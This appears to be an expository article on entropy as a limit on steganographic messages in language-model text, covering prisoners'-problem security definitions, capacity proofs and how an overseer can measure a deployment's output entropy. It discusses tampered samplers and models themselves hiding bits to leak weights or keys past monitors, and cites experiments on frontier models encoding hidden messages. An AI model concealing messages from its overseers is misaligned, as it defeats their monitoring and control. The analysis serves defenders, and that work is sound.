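# Output entropy as a limit on hidden messages in language model text

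## Sampled text, hidden messages and the measures of information

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside another message that looks ordinary. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, offer a new way to do this. They write by choosing one word or word fragment after another, and at many points several choices would read equally well. Whoever controls the choice can use it to encode a message, for example by writing "begin" for yes and "start" for no. A reader who knows the code can then recover the answer from a sentence that looks ordinary to everyone else.

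This works only where the text could have continued in more than one way, because a continuation that was certain conveys no information. A hidden message can't hold more bits than the text's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text was. People who run language models care about this limit because hidden messages could leak passwords, private documents or the model itself.

### How a model's text comes about

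A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Teaching slides from Stanford University split the writing into two steps. First, the model uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Then a much simpler program, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text, and the two steps repeat until the answer ends.

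What the model produces in the first step is a list of raw scores called logits, one per token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the standard conversion into probabilities, the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens' probabilities and a high one flattens them. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1 have probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. According to the *sampling params* documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, sampling at T = 0 is greedy, which means it always picks the top-scoring token.

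The draws are pseudorandom. A generator computes them from a starting number called the seed, so the same probabilities and seed should produce the same text. In practice, the text sometimes differs. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response under a fixed seed. Rinberg and colleagues trace such differences to floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions changes the last digits of a sum and occasionally the token chosen. This is usually called numerical nondeterminism.

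### The prisoners' problem and two kinds of sender

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described two accomplices who are locked in separate cells and want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters through trustees who work for him, provided he can read everything. He allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners accept his terms because they have no other way to coordinate, so they must hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

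The roles have stayed the same since. The prisoner who writes is the sender, the one who reads is the receiver, and the warden is the overseer. The hidden plan is the payload, measured in bits, and the arrangement's capacity is the largest payload it can pass reliably.

The study of hidden messages grew out of arms control. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, recalls systems for checking compliance with a nuclear test ban, where messages passed through a "host" who had to be able to verify that they held nothing beyond the agreed content. The receiver had to be sure that the host had not forged them. In Simmons's simplest example, every permitted message has two encrypted forms, and both decrypt under the host's key to the same text. The host finds the text he expected, while the receiver learns one extra bit from which of the two forms arrived. Simmons also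 showed that hidden bits in this kind of system use up the redundancy that proves a message genuine, so each one reduces authentication by one bit.

With a language model, two quite different things can play the sender.

In one case, the sampler as sender, the software around the model hides the message. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a compromised server that leaks model weights (the numbers that make up the model), private prompts or any other data by encoding the bits in its choice among plausible next tokens. The model's probabilities are correct, but the sampler picks tokens to suit the message instead of drawing them at random from those probabilities.

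In the other case, the model is the sender. It shifts its own token probabilities so that the text, though sampled correctly, carries information to the receiver. The distinction matters a great deal for defence because rerunning the same model and comparing the results will catch a sampler that strays from the model's probabilities, but if the model itself alters those probabilities, the rerun will reproduce them. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scheme guards against a malicious serving system and offers no defence where a model gives away its weights as "intended behavior".

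*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* tested leading models of 2025 and found that under ordinary conditions they could not encode even short messages without a monitor noticing. They could when the experimenters gave them an unmonitored scratchpad and let them agree on a code beforehand. Those models are old by now, so their failures are weak evidence about current models, though their successes probably remain more relevant.

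In a hypothetical deployment, a company runs an assistant that reviews its programmers' code. The assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, each 300 tokens long. The company is the overseer, and the receiver is an outsider who can read the review comments. These figures and the entropy figure below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

### Measuring information on two tokens

Suppose that at one point in a review the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 and "fine" a probability of 0.1. This one choice is enough to define five useful measures of information.

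The **surprisal** of a single outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. "Safe" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits, and "fine" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero.

**Shannon entropy** is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

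A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, so this choice holds a little under half a coin toss.

**Min-entropy** is the surprisal of the most likely outcome, here 0.152 bits. It measures how well a single guess can do, and someone who always guesses "safe" is right nine times in ten. Min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy and can fall far below it. If half of all reviews read "No issues found" and the other half are spread evenly over about a million different texts (2²⁰ of them), the Shannon entropy is 11 bits and the min-entropy is one bit. Shannon entropy is an average, so it doesn't show that half the reviews have almost no room for a hidden message.

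Entropy also depends on what the observer already knows. If the overseer holds the model, the prompt and every other input fixed, only the sampling entropy remains, which comes from the random draws. A receiver who has not seen the reviewed file is more uncertain about the answer, because it also varies with the file. Any input that affects the output and that the overseer does not hold fixed is a private input, and it can make a text informative even when the sampling entropy is zero.

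**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defines it as the reduction in entropy I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Suppose a tampered sampler has a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For a 0 it always writes "safe", and for a 1 it writes "fine" one time in five and "safe" otherwise. Knowing the bit leaves an average of 0.361 bits of entropy in the token, so the token and the bit share 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108 bits. The overall probability of "fine" is still exactly one in ten, so an overseer who only counts words would miss the roughly 0.1 bits leaked by each token.

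**KL divergence**, which Cachin calls relative entropy, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is the average extra surprisal when text drawn from P is scored with the probabilities of Q. Suppose a tampered sampler writes "safe" and "fine" equally often, so that each token can carry one hidden bit. Its text has an average surprisal of 1.737 bits under the honest probabilities but an entropy of only one bit, so the divergence is 0.737 bits. Scoring honest text with the tampered distribution gives 0.531 bits instead, so the order of the two distributions matters. The tampered sampler can pass more than the 0.469 bits that the honest choice contains only by raising the entropy of its output, and this change produces the divergence.

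KL divergence is useful here because it determines how quickly an overseer can tell two sources apart. Cachin takes this result, known as Stein's lemma, from statistics. If the overseer accepts a fixed rate of false alarms and sees n independent samples, the probability that the best test misses the tampering shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −nD, where D is the divergence from honest text to altered text. At 0.531 bits, twenty such choices reduce the chance of a miss to about one in 1,500. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the lemma is exact only in the limit of long texts and real tokens depend on one another.

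Suppose the code-review assistant's sampling entropy averages 0.4 bits per token over whole answers. This is somewhat less than the entropy of the two-word choice above, because many tokens in a review are nearly certain. Token entropies add up when each is computed given the tokens before it, so a 300-token answer has 120 bits of entropy and a day's output has 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes.

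Whether 150 kilobytes a day is a lot depends on what there is to steal. At that ceiling, this assistant would take more than 18,000 years to leak the one-terabyte model that Rinberg and colleagues use as an example. But a valuable secret can be much smaller. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, a wry survey of the older field, Millen argues that the most valuable thing on a computer is probably a 512-bit encryption key, which nobody can keep secret for long even if it leaks at one bit per second. A key of that size would fit in five of this assistant's answers.

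### From covert channels to definitions of security

Before Simmons described his prisoners, Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it sent none of the data to the program's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open. Others are stranger. A program can vary its load on the machine so that another program running at the same time can read bits from the changes in speed. It can also encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner must get a copy of the bill.

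Lampson used the term "covert channels" only for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel that someone might abuse, and a model's answer would belong in the same class. Millen records that later researchers drew the categories differently, and he reserves the term "information hiding" for illicit information carried inside permitted content. In the broad sense now common, a covert channel is any way of passing information through an output meant to carry something else, which includes a chatbot's word choices.

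Two of Lampson's remarks still apply. He wrote that a suitably restricted form of bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", though eliminating it takes far more drastic measures. He also wrote that where blocking a covert channel costs too much, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may settle for a bound on the channel's capacity.

Lampson asked how much information could get out. The theorists who took up the prisoners' problem also asked whether the warden could tell that a message was hidden. Christian Cachin gave the first of the two standard answers in 1998. He compared the cover distribution, which is the probability distribution of text with nothing hidden in it, with the distribution of text that carries a payload. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the KL divergence from the cover distribution to the payload distribution is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.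 With perfect security the two distributions are identical, so the warden can do no better than guess. With ε-security, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2 to the power −ε. If the divergence is three bits over a whole answer, such a warden will miss the message at least one time in eight, whatever test he uses.

Cachin acknowledged that his definition of security is only as good as one's model of innocent text. If two prisoners normally exchanged random bits, a message encrypted with a one-time pad (a cipher whose output looks exactly like random bits) would be perfectly secure by his definition, but no warden would allow such traffic.

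In 2002, *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, shifted the question from what a warden could detect in principle to what he could detect with a feasible amount of computing. In their definition, the warden may draw any number of samples of innocent communication. He then gets access to a source that is either the hiding scheme or more innocent communication, and he must say which. His advantage is the difference between how often he reports a hidden message when the scheme is at work and how often he does so when it is not. A scheme is secure if no warden within given limits on running time and number of queries has an advantage above a small ε. In the 2009 journal version, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, the warden knows the hiding method, the distribution of innocent messages and the history of the conversation, and he chooses the secret messages himself. He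 does not know only the key that sender and receiver share and which source he has been given.

The two definitions can give opposite results, even for ordinary sampling. A sampler with a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different answers to a given prompt, while truly random draws could produce vastly more long ones. Some texts that are possible with truly random draws are therefore impossible with the seed, which is enough to make Cachin's divergence infinite. Yet if the generator is good, no feasible test could distinguish the seeded sampler's answers from truly random draws.

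Hopper and his co-authors also dropped the assumption, used in Cachin's results for repeated messages, that each message is an independent draw, which fits language badly. In their model, the distribution of each new block of a message depends on everything sent before, as it does in a language model. Their constructions require each block to have a min-entropy above some floor. Hopper and colleagues explain in the later version that without such a condition, the information content of the sender's messages could be driven to zero.

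Both definitions need a known cover distribution, and whether the company with the code-review assistant has one depends on which sender it suspects. If it suspects the sampler, it can use the probabilities that a clean copy of the model computes, but if it suspects the model, it has no clean copy. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, call the attempt to construct a cover distribution for a model's reasoning circular, since collecting innocent samples means already knowing which samples are innocent. Borrowing another model's distribution may not help either, because normal reasoning differs a good deal from one model to the next. They instead measure how much more useful the text is to a reader who may know the code than to an equally capable reader who does not.

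## Proving that hidden bits cannot exceed output entropy

The definitions of Cachin and of Hopper and colleagues concern whether an overseer could notice a hidden message. The message's maximum size is a separate question with a simpler answer. The proof that hidden bits cannot exceed output entropy takes three lines and needs neither a cover distribution nor any assumption about the sender's and receiver's computing power.

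### The proof

Let M be the hidden message, Y the text the receiver gets, K the key (everything the sender and receiver agreed on in advance), and C the public context, such as the prompt and the conversation so far. M is independent of K and C taken together, so someone who knows both learns nothing about M from them.

The receiver tries to work out M from Y, K and C. The mutual information between message and text, given the key and the context, measures what the text adds to his knowledge:

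I(M;Y|K,C) = H(Y|K,C) − H(Y|M,K,C)

I(M;Y|K,C) ≤ H(Y|K,C)

H(Y|K,C) ≤ H(Y|C)

The equality is the definition of mutual information. The next line drops H(Y|M,K,C), the uncertainty about the text that remains once the message, key and context are known. Entropy is never negative, so dropping this term can't make the right-hand side smaller. The last line no longer conditions on the key. Losing information can't reduce uncertainty on average, so the entropy stays the same or rises.

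Now suppose the receiver always recovers the message, so that H(M|Y,K,C) = 0. The key and context reveal nothing by themselves, which means H(M|K,C) = H(M). Therefore

H(M) = H(M|K,C) − H(M|Y,K,C) = I(M;Y|K,C) ≤ H(Y|C)

An answer with 120 bits of entropy can't reliably carry a message with more than 120. This limit holds for any hiding method, whether the sampler or the model sends the message.

H(M) measures the receiver's uncertainty about the message, which can be far smaller than the message's length. If two prisoners have already agreed on two escape plans, a single bit is enough to pick one, however long the plans are. Likewise, a receiver who already has half of a 512-bit encryption key needs only the other 256 bits. Applying the bound to a particular secret therefore requires accounting for what the receiver already knows.

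Y also has to include everything the receiver can observe. If he can see when each answer arrives, the arrival times belong in Y and their entropy counts toward the bound. A bound computed from tokens alone would not cover a program that signals through its load on the machine, as in Lampson's example.

The entropies of successive answers add up, provided that each is computed given everything public that came before it. The code-review assistant's 10,000 answers a day can therefore carry at most 1.2 million hidden bits in total, which the sender may distribute as he likes. This limit assumes that nobody who knows the message writes the prompts. If an accomplice inside the company chooses prompts to suit the message, and the receiver can see them, the prompts also carry information.

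### Why a longer key does not help

The proof assumes the receiver already knows the key. The key fixes the codebook, but the receiver still needs the text to identify which message in that codebook the sender meant. A million-bit key would let the two parties choose among 2^1,000,000 codebooks, but the same limit applies to the text whichever they choose.

In Cachin's example, prisoners normally exchange random bits, and the sender can replace n of those bits with an n-bit message encrypted with an n-bit one-time pad. The payload then exactly equals the entropy limit, so the key adds nothing to the payload's size.

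A hidden message can appear to exceed the bound if the key already contains part of it. The independence assumption then fails, because the receiver had that part before reading the text. The text still supplies at most H(Y|C) bits of the rest.

A secret key can make the message hard to notice. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin study schemes whose output has exactly the same distribution as innocent text. They note that a fixed code generally could not preserve that distribution without a secret key. Their scheme requires a key of log₂ N! bits to hide a message in N symbols. For 300 symbols that is about 2,041 bits, seventeen times the 120 bits of entropy in one of the code-review assistant's answers.

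Even this use of a key is unnecessary if the payload already looks like random bits. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2011) gives a method that preserves the distribution in that case without any secret key. An observer can then read the hidden bits but can't tell whether they are a message or noise. In practice, the sender would get such a payload by encrypting the message, so a key is usually still needed before the bits are hidden.

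### What the sender gains by tolerating errors

The proof assumed perfect recovery. If the receiver gets the whole message wrong with probability ε, a result called Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty he can have left:

H(M|Y,K,C) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(q − 1)

Here q is the number of possible messages and h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The reasoning is that someone could clear up the receiver's remaining doubt by telling him whether he had erred, which takes h(ε) bits on average, and if so which of the other q − 1 messages was right. For a message of ℓ random bits, putting this into the earlier proof gives

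ℓ ≤ (H(Y|C) + h(ε)) / (1 − ε)

With 120 bits of entropy, an error rate of 1% raises the limit on message size to 121.3 bits, and 10% raises it to 133.9. At 50% the limit is 242 bits, which a sender could nearly reach by writing a stock sentence half the time and otherwise choosing one of 2²³⁸ texts to convey a 238-bit message. The output would have 120 bits of entropy, and the message would arrive only half the time, so on average no more than 120 bits would get through.

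Rinberg and colleagues rearrange Fano's inequality to find the minimum number of transmissions a message needs. At 120 bits per answer, a 512-bit encryption key takes at least five answers if the receiver must recover it with certainty. The minimum is still five if the receiver accepts a 1% chance of getting the key wrong, and drops to four at 10%.

Some thieves can tolerate a few wrong bits scattered through the message. The inequality then applies to each bit separately, with q = 2, and the limit becomes ℓ ≤ H(Y|C) / (1 − h(δ)), where δ is the share of wrong bits. The limit rises from 120 bits to 130 if one bit in a hundred can be wrong, and to 240 if 11 in a hundred can be. Someone stealing model weights could accept such errors if the model still works with slightly damaged numbers.

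A receiver who can test guesses also needs fewer hidden bits. If the text narrows the secret to L candidates, at most log₂ L bits of uncertainty remain, and he can try the candidates one by one. With a trillion guesses (about 2⁴⁰), he needs only 472 bits of a 512-bit key, which could fit in four answers. A defender calculating how many answers a secret would take should first subtract the bits the receiver could find by searching.

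### The entropy of the text actually sent

In the proof, Y is the text that leaves the system. If a tampered sampler has changed the distribution of Y, the entropy of Y can differ from that of innocent text. This is how the earlier sampler that wrote "safe" and "fine" equally often could pass more than the 0.469 bits of the honest choice.

The gap can be very large. If the assistant's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a sampler that ignores the model can reach 16.6 bits per token, or nearly 5,000 per answer instead of 120. The result would be obvious gibberish. But if the sampler follows the model in 99 answers out of 100 and fills the hundredth with random tokens, the average is about 169 bits per answer, still 40% more than 120.

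So a claim that a deployment leaks at most 120 bits per answer needs both a calculation of the cover distribution's entropy and evidence that the text follows that distribution. Without a match, the text's entropy may differ from the cover distribution's. If a match cannot be verified, the surprisal of the text under a reference model can replace its entropy, as a later section explains.

With pseudorandom sampling, a 64-bit seed limits an honest sampler's output to 64 bits of entropy, even if the entropy calculated from the token probabilities is 120 bits. But a tampered sampler could ignore the seed and use all 120 bits, so the limit on hidden bits should be calculated from the token probabilities.

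Rinberg and colleagues also state their version of the bound, Theorem B.2, for the text actually sent. Under the theorem, a scheme can't be perfectly correct if the entropy of the message exceeds the entropy of the sent text, rounded up to a whole number of bits. They argue that if the receiver can recover the message from the text, then compressing the text also compresses the message, and no method can compress a message below its entropy on average.

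The theorem is true, but its proof makes a small error by assuming that some code for the text has an average length no greater than the entropy rounded up. Three texts with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, which rounds up to 1, but the best prefix code (one in which no codeword is the start of another) averages 1.2 bits. The standard guarantee is only that the best prefix code averages less than the entropy plus one bit. The three-line proof does not need this assumption, and its limit is slightly tighter because it does not round the entropy up.

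Rinberg and colleagues give another formula that subtracts the KL divergence between sent and innocent text from the entropy of the sent text. They don't prove it, and they restrict it to schemes whose divergence is close to zero, where the subtraction hardly matters. It would fail as a general limit because it gives 1 − 0.737 = 0.263 bits for the tampered two-word sampler, which passes one bit per token.

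### Why min-entropy gives a different answer

Imagine that the code-review assistant gives one stock answer with probability 0.99, and that the remaining 1% of probability is divided evenly among 2¹⁰⁰ other answers. Each of those has a surprisal of 100 + log₂ 100 = 106.64 bits, so the Shannon entropy is

0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 106.64 = 1.08 bits

The min-entropy is the surprisal of the stock answer, 0.0145 bits. The two figures differ by a factor of about 75.

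Shannon entropy is the right measure for the total leak over many answers. At 10,000 answers a day, it gives about 10,800 bits, enough for 21 encryption keys of 512 bits. About 100 of the day's answers will be rare ones that can carry 100 bits each, and the sender can encode about 800 more bits in the choice of which answers are rare. Multiplying the min-entropy by 10,000 gives only 145 bits, so a defender who used that as the limit would badly underestimate the risk.

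Min-entropy measures how much a sender can count on delivering in one particular answer without changing the distribution, which here is almost nothing. To convey a single bit with certainty, he needs one set of answers for 0 and another for 1, each used half the time. But the stock answer has to appear 99% of the time, and it can belong to only one of the sets. If he leaves the distribution unchanged, the receiver will get the bit right at most 51 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing.

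In Hopper and colleagues' general argument, a scheme hides λ bits in every fixed-length block of text. For a given key, the most likely innocent block can stand for only one of the 2^λ messages, so it should appear no more than once in 2^λ blocks. If λ is larger than the min-entropy, the block appears less often than it would in innocent text. A warden who takes enough samples will notice the shortage, though the number he needs grows exponentially with the min-entropy. A few dozen samples are plenty for a stock answer that should appear 99% of the time, but no one could collect enough at 120 bits of min-entropy.

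When min-entropy is high, a defender can't rely on a detector to rule out long hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues restate a result from the original Hopper paper: for any detector that runs in feasible time, some scheme can hide messages nearly as long as the min-entropy of innocent text, and the detector flags that scheme's output hardly more often than it flags honest text. The scheme itself may need an infeasible amount of computing, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could run it. A low min-entropy doesn't rule out long hidden messages either, since the stock-answer example has almost none and still allows thousands of bits a day.

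The difference between the two measures matters much less in long texts with many small choices. Take 1,000 independent choices between "safe" at 0.9 and "fine" at 0.1. The most likely text is "safe" repeated 1,000 times, with a surprisal of 152 bits, but it is too improbable ever to be seen in practice. The texts that occur contain about 100 instances of "fine", and their surprisal is usually within 30 bits or so of the Shannon entropy of 469 bits. A sender who accepts a small chance of failure can therefore plan to hide close to 469 bits.

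### How close a sender can come to the bound

Several theorems show that senders can come close to the upper limit, at least when the receiver gets the text unaltered and the sender knows enough about the text's distribution. This matters because the limit would have little practical use if real senders fell far short of it.

Wang and Moulin find the exact capacity under perfect security when each symbol of innocent text is drawn independently from a known distribution. If the sender may compose the text freely and the warden only reads it, the capacity equals the Shannon entropy of innocent text. Requiring perfect undetectability therefore doesn't reduce the payload below the entropy.

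Their other results show that if the sender must start from a given text and make only limited changes, the capacity falls to the entropy of the altered text given the original. This would apply to an assistant that may only touch up a document someone else supplies. If the warden alters the text in transit, the capacity for a sender who composes freely falls to the mutual information between the text sent and the text received, under the most damaging alteration the warden may make. Paraphrasing, for example, could destroy hidden bits that depend on exact wording.

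The sender doesn't always need to know the distribution in full. In *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, Ryabko and Ryabko prove that, for independent draws from an unknown distribution, the hidden bits per symbol approach the Shannon entropy as blocks grow longer, with no decoding errors and no change to the distribution. They also give a guarantee for blocks of a fixed size. For 100 draws of "safe" or "fine" at 0.9 and 0.1, it comes to about 41 hidden bits, against an entropy limit of 46.9 bits.

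Symbols in language are not independent of each other. Ryabko and Ryabko extended the result to sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The sender needs to know only a bound on that number, and the rate again approaches the entropy. They also proved that some such assumption is necessary. For some sources within one bit of the maximum possible entropy, any perfectly secure scheme with a steady payload per symbol would have to be an exponentially long program. They suspect that human writing may be a source of this kind.

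That gives the defender little help against a tampered sampler. Nobody has a usable description of the distribution of human writing, but a language model is such a description for its own text, and the sampler receives the probability of every possible next token.

The difference is clearest in the theorems about senders who don't know those probabilities and can only request samples. Hopper and colleagues prove that such a sender can hide λ bits in a block whose min-entropy is somewhat above λ, using about 2^λ samples. With λ = 20 and a min-entropy of 40 bits, the sender needs about a million samples per block, and decoding fails roughly once in 50,000 blocks even with an ideal key. They also show that no scheme of this type that must work for any kind of innocent text can hide appreciably more than log₂ t bits per block from t samples, so the bandwidth is close to optimal for a sender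 who can only sample.

Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, extend the lower limit on the number of samples to every scheme that relies only on samples and a known min-entropy. When the scheme is nearly perfectly secure and reliable, hiding w bits per document takes at least about 2^w / (2e) samples per document on some kinds of innocent text, where e is about 2.718. That is about 190 samples for 10 bits, 190,000 for 20 bits, and 2 × 10³⁵ for the full 120 bits of a code review. A sender who can ask for continuations of a partly written answer could treat each sentence as a document and need far fewer samples. Hiding 10 bits in each of twelve sentences would take at least about 2,300 samples in total.

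Needing so many samples is an obstacle for a program that sits between the model and the user and sees only finished text. It would have to request hundreds or thousands of samples for every answer it delivered, which should be visible in the usage records. A compromised server that reads the token probabilities directly avoids this problem, and Dedić and colleagues note that schemes which use more knowledge of the text's distribution can be far more efficient. It is safest to assume that such a server can send roughly as many hidden bits as the output's entropy allows, and the payloads achieved on language models, reported in the next section, support this assumption.

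### Sampling entropy and private input

In the proof, C was simply whatever is public. To apply the bound to a deployment, it helps to separate the inputs. Let X be the public context, S the private input and R any randomness that the overseer supplies. Then

H(Y|X,R) = H(Y|X,S,R) + I(S;Y|X,R)

This is the definition of mutual information again, rearranged. The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the text for someone who knows the context and the overseer's randomness but not the private input. H(Y|X,S,R) is the sampling entropy, the uncertainty that remains when every input is known. I(S;Y|X,R) measures how much the text depends on the private input.

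A tampered sampler uses the sampling entropy. If its message is independent of the private input, as when it leaks model weights, its payload is at most H(Y|X,S,R). The proof is the same as before, with S and R added to what the receiver knows. A receiver who doesn't know them cannot recover more. But if the sampler leaks the private input, it can use both terms, for a payload of up to H(Y|X,R).

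When the model is the sender, it cannot use the sampling entropy to carry a message, because an honest sampler makes its draws without regard to any message. The model can send a message only by making the text depend on information that it has and the receiver lacks. Its payload is at most I(S;Y|X,R). A secret that the model memorised in training counts as part of S, since the receiver is uncertain about it.

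Suppose the secret bit that sways the choice of word in the earlier example is now whether a file contains a flaw that only the model has seen. The model calls a flawed file "fine" one time in five and "safe" otherwise, and it always calls any other file "safe". The word's entropy is 0.469 bits, of which 0.361 are sampling entropy and 0.108 are dependence on the file.

Suppose the overseer now supplies the random number behind each draw, and the sampler computes the word from it exactly. For one number in five, the word is "fine" if the file is flawed and "safe" if it isn't. For the rest, the word is "safe" either way. The sampling entropy is now zero and the total has fallen to 0.2 bits, but the part that depends on the file has risen from 0.108 bits to the full 0.2. Only a receiver who knows the random numbers benefits from this increase, because he can use them to separate the model's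 signal from sampling noise. For a receiver who doesn't know them, the word still conveys 0.108 bits.

The code-review assistant's 120 bits per answer include only sampling entropy. They limit how much a sampler can leak if it keeps to the model's probabilities and the leaked information is unrelated to the file. The model could also reveal information by making its comments depend on the file, and that amount needs a separate estimate. The overseer can't get this estimate from the token probabilities of a single answer, because it depends on how the answer would have changed with a different file.

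## Measuring the entropy of a deployment's text

The code-review assistant's 0.4 bits per token is an assumption. A company can measure the value for its own assistant if it can run a clean copy of the model and read its token probabilities. The prompt and the reviewed file stay fixed during the measurement, so the result is the sampling entropy alone.

### The procedure

The company first fixes everything that affects the token probabilities: the model version, the system prompt, the user's prompt and files, the temperature and the length limit. Many deployments drop unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and the company should calculate the entropy from these rescaled values.

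Next, the company draws a random sample of prompts from its logs and has the clean copy answer them. It can't use the answers users received, because a tampered sampler may have produced them.

There are two ways to get an entropy from the sampled answers. One uses the chain rule, by which the entropy of an answer Y to a prompt x is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

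H(Y|x) = Σ_t H(Y_t | x, Y_1, …, Y_{t−1})

There are two ways to estimate H(Y|x) from sampled answers. The first is to calculate the entropy at each position from the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, then add up these entropies over the answer. The second needs only the probability of the token that the sampler picked at each position. Adding up the surprisals of the picked tokens gives the surprisal of the whole answer. Averaged over many answers, either sum approaches H(Y|x).

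For long answers, adding up token entropies and using surprisal give nearly the same result. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use a theorem that the gap per token shrinks towards zero as an answer grows. When they checked this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, the spread of the average surprisal fell sharply within the first ten tokens. They therefore add up token entropies for short answers and use surprisal, which takes less compute, for long ones. They sample 50 answers per prompt.

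They also warn that averaging the surprisals of sampled tokens systematically underestimates entropy, because small samples miss rare tokens. The average is actually unbiased, and their own figure for long answers is an average of this kind, but a typical small sample can still give an estimate that is far too low. In the earlier example, an assistant gives one stock answer 99% of the time and spreads the rest over 2¹⁰⁰ others. About 60% of the time, fifty sampled answers will contain only the stock answer. The average surprisal is then 0.0145 bits, while the true entropy is 1.08 bits. Using token entropies instead gives only 0.08 bits if the first token settles whether the stock answer follows.

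The result needs an error bar. If the company samples 400 prompts, gets one answer to each, and finds that the answers' entropies average 120 bits with a standard deviation of 60 bits, the standard error is 60/√400 = 3 bits, and a 95% interval runs from about 114 to 126 bits. If the company samples several answers per prompt, it should first average their entropies and count each prompt as one observation, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

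This interval doesn't cover kinds of answer that don't appear in the sample. By a standard rule of thumb, at 95% confidence, something absent from n independent samples could make up as much as 3/n of the total. For 400 samples that is 0.75% of answers. An answer made of random tokens has no more than about 5,000 bits, so the unseen answers could add at most about 37 bits to the average. Sampling 4,000 prompts would cut this to under 4 bits.

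The last step is to multiply the average entropy per answer by the number of answers per day. For 10,000 answers, an average of 120 bits gives the earlier figure of 150 kilobytes a day, and the interval around that average gives a range of roughly 143 to 157 kilobytes.

### Choosing the prompts

A sample from the logs gives the average entropy of the assistant's text in ordinary use. This average may be too low if a sender can influence the prompts, because some prompts produce much less predictable text than others.

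Yang and colleagues found that context can raise entropy in several ways. When they replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the entropy of the continuation jumped, then declined as the model wrote more. In a simulated task for an AI agent, they presented a plan and then feedback that matched expectations, upset part of the plan or was random noise. Upsetting or random feedback raised the entropy of the next step, though less so in heavily trained chat models. Longer and more detailed instructions didn't always make the output more predictable, and in a task where the prompt listed words to avoid, extra constraints could make it less predictable.

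If one in a hundred prompts to the code-review assistant asks for a long list of made-up identifiers, and the reply has 4 bits of entropy per token, the average entropy per answer rises only from 120 bits to about 131. But each of these unusual answers has 1,200 bits, enough to hold two 512-bit encryption keys, whereas holding just one key would take five ordinary answers. If outsiders can submit code for review, they can probably also submit text that steers the assistant towards such replies.

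The company should also measure output entropy on prompts written to raise it as far as possible, and use that higher figure for any traffic a sender could influence. The average from the logs is a fair budget only for other traffic.

### Lengths and units

Multiplying the average entropy per token by the average length can give the wrong total. Suppose half the answers have 100 tokens and half have 500, so the average length is 300. If the short ones have 0.6 bits per token and the long ones 0.2, their totals are 60 and 100 bits, for an average of 80. If the two rates are swapped, the totals are 20 and 300, for an average of 160. In both cases the average rate per answer is 0.4, and multiplying the averages gives 120. Adding up the entropy of each whole answer before averaging gives the correct figure.

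This mistake is easy to make with published numbers. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, often report "policy entropy". In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), this is the total entropy of each answer's tokens divided by the answer's length, then averaged over answers. A 500-token answer therefore counts as much as a 100-token one, so the figure can't simply be multiplied by an average length to get the average entropy per answer.

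The length of an answer can also carry information. The model ends an answer by producing an end token, which has some probability at every position, so the measurement has to include this token among the candidates. If an answer could stop with equal probability at any of 256 lengths, its length alone would carry 8 bits. Yang and colleagues treat short answers as if they continued with more end tokens, each with probability 1, which add no entropy.

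Another mistake is to mix up units. Much machine-learning software uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. At 0.4 nats per token, a 300-token answer has about 173 bits of entropy, but someone who mistook the nats for bits would calculate 120.

### Tokens and visible strings

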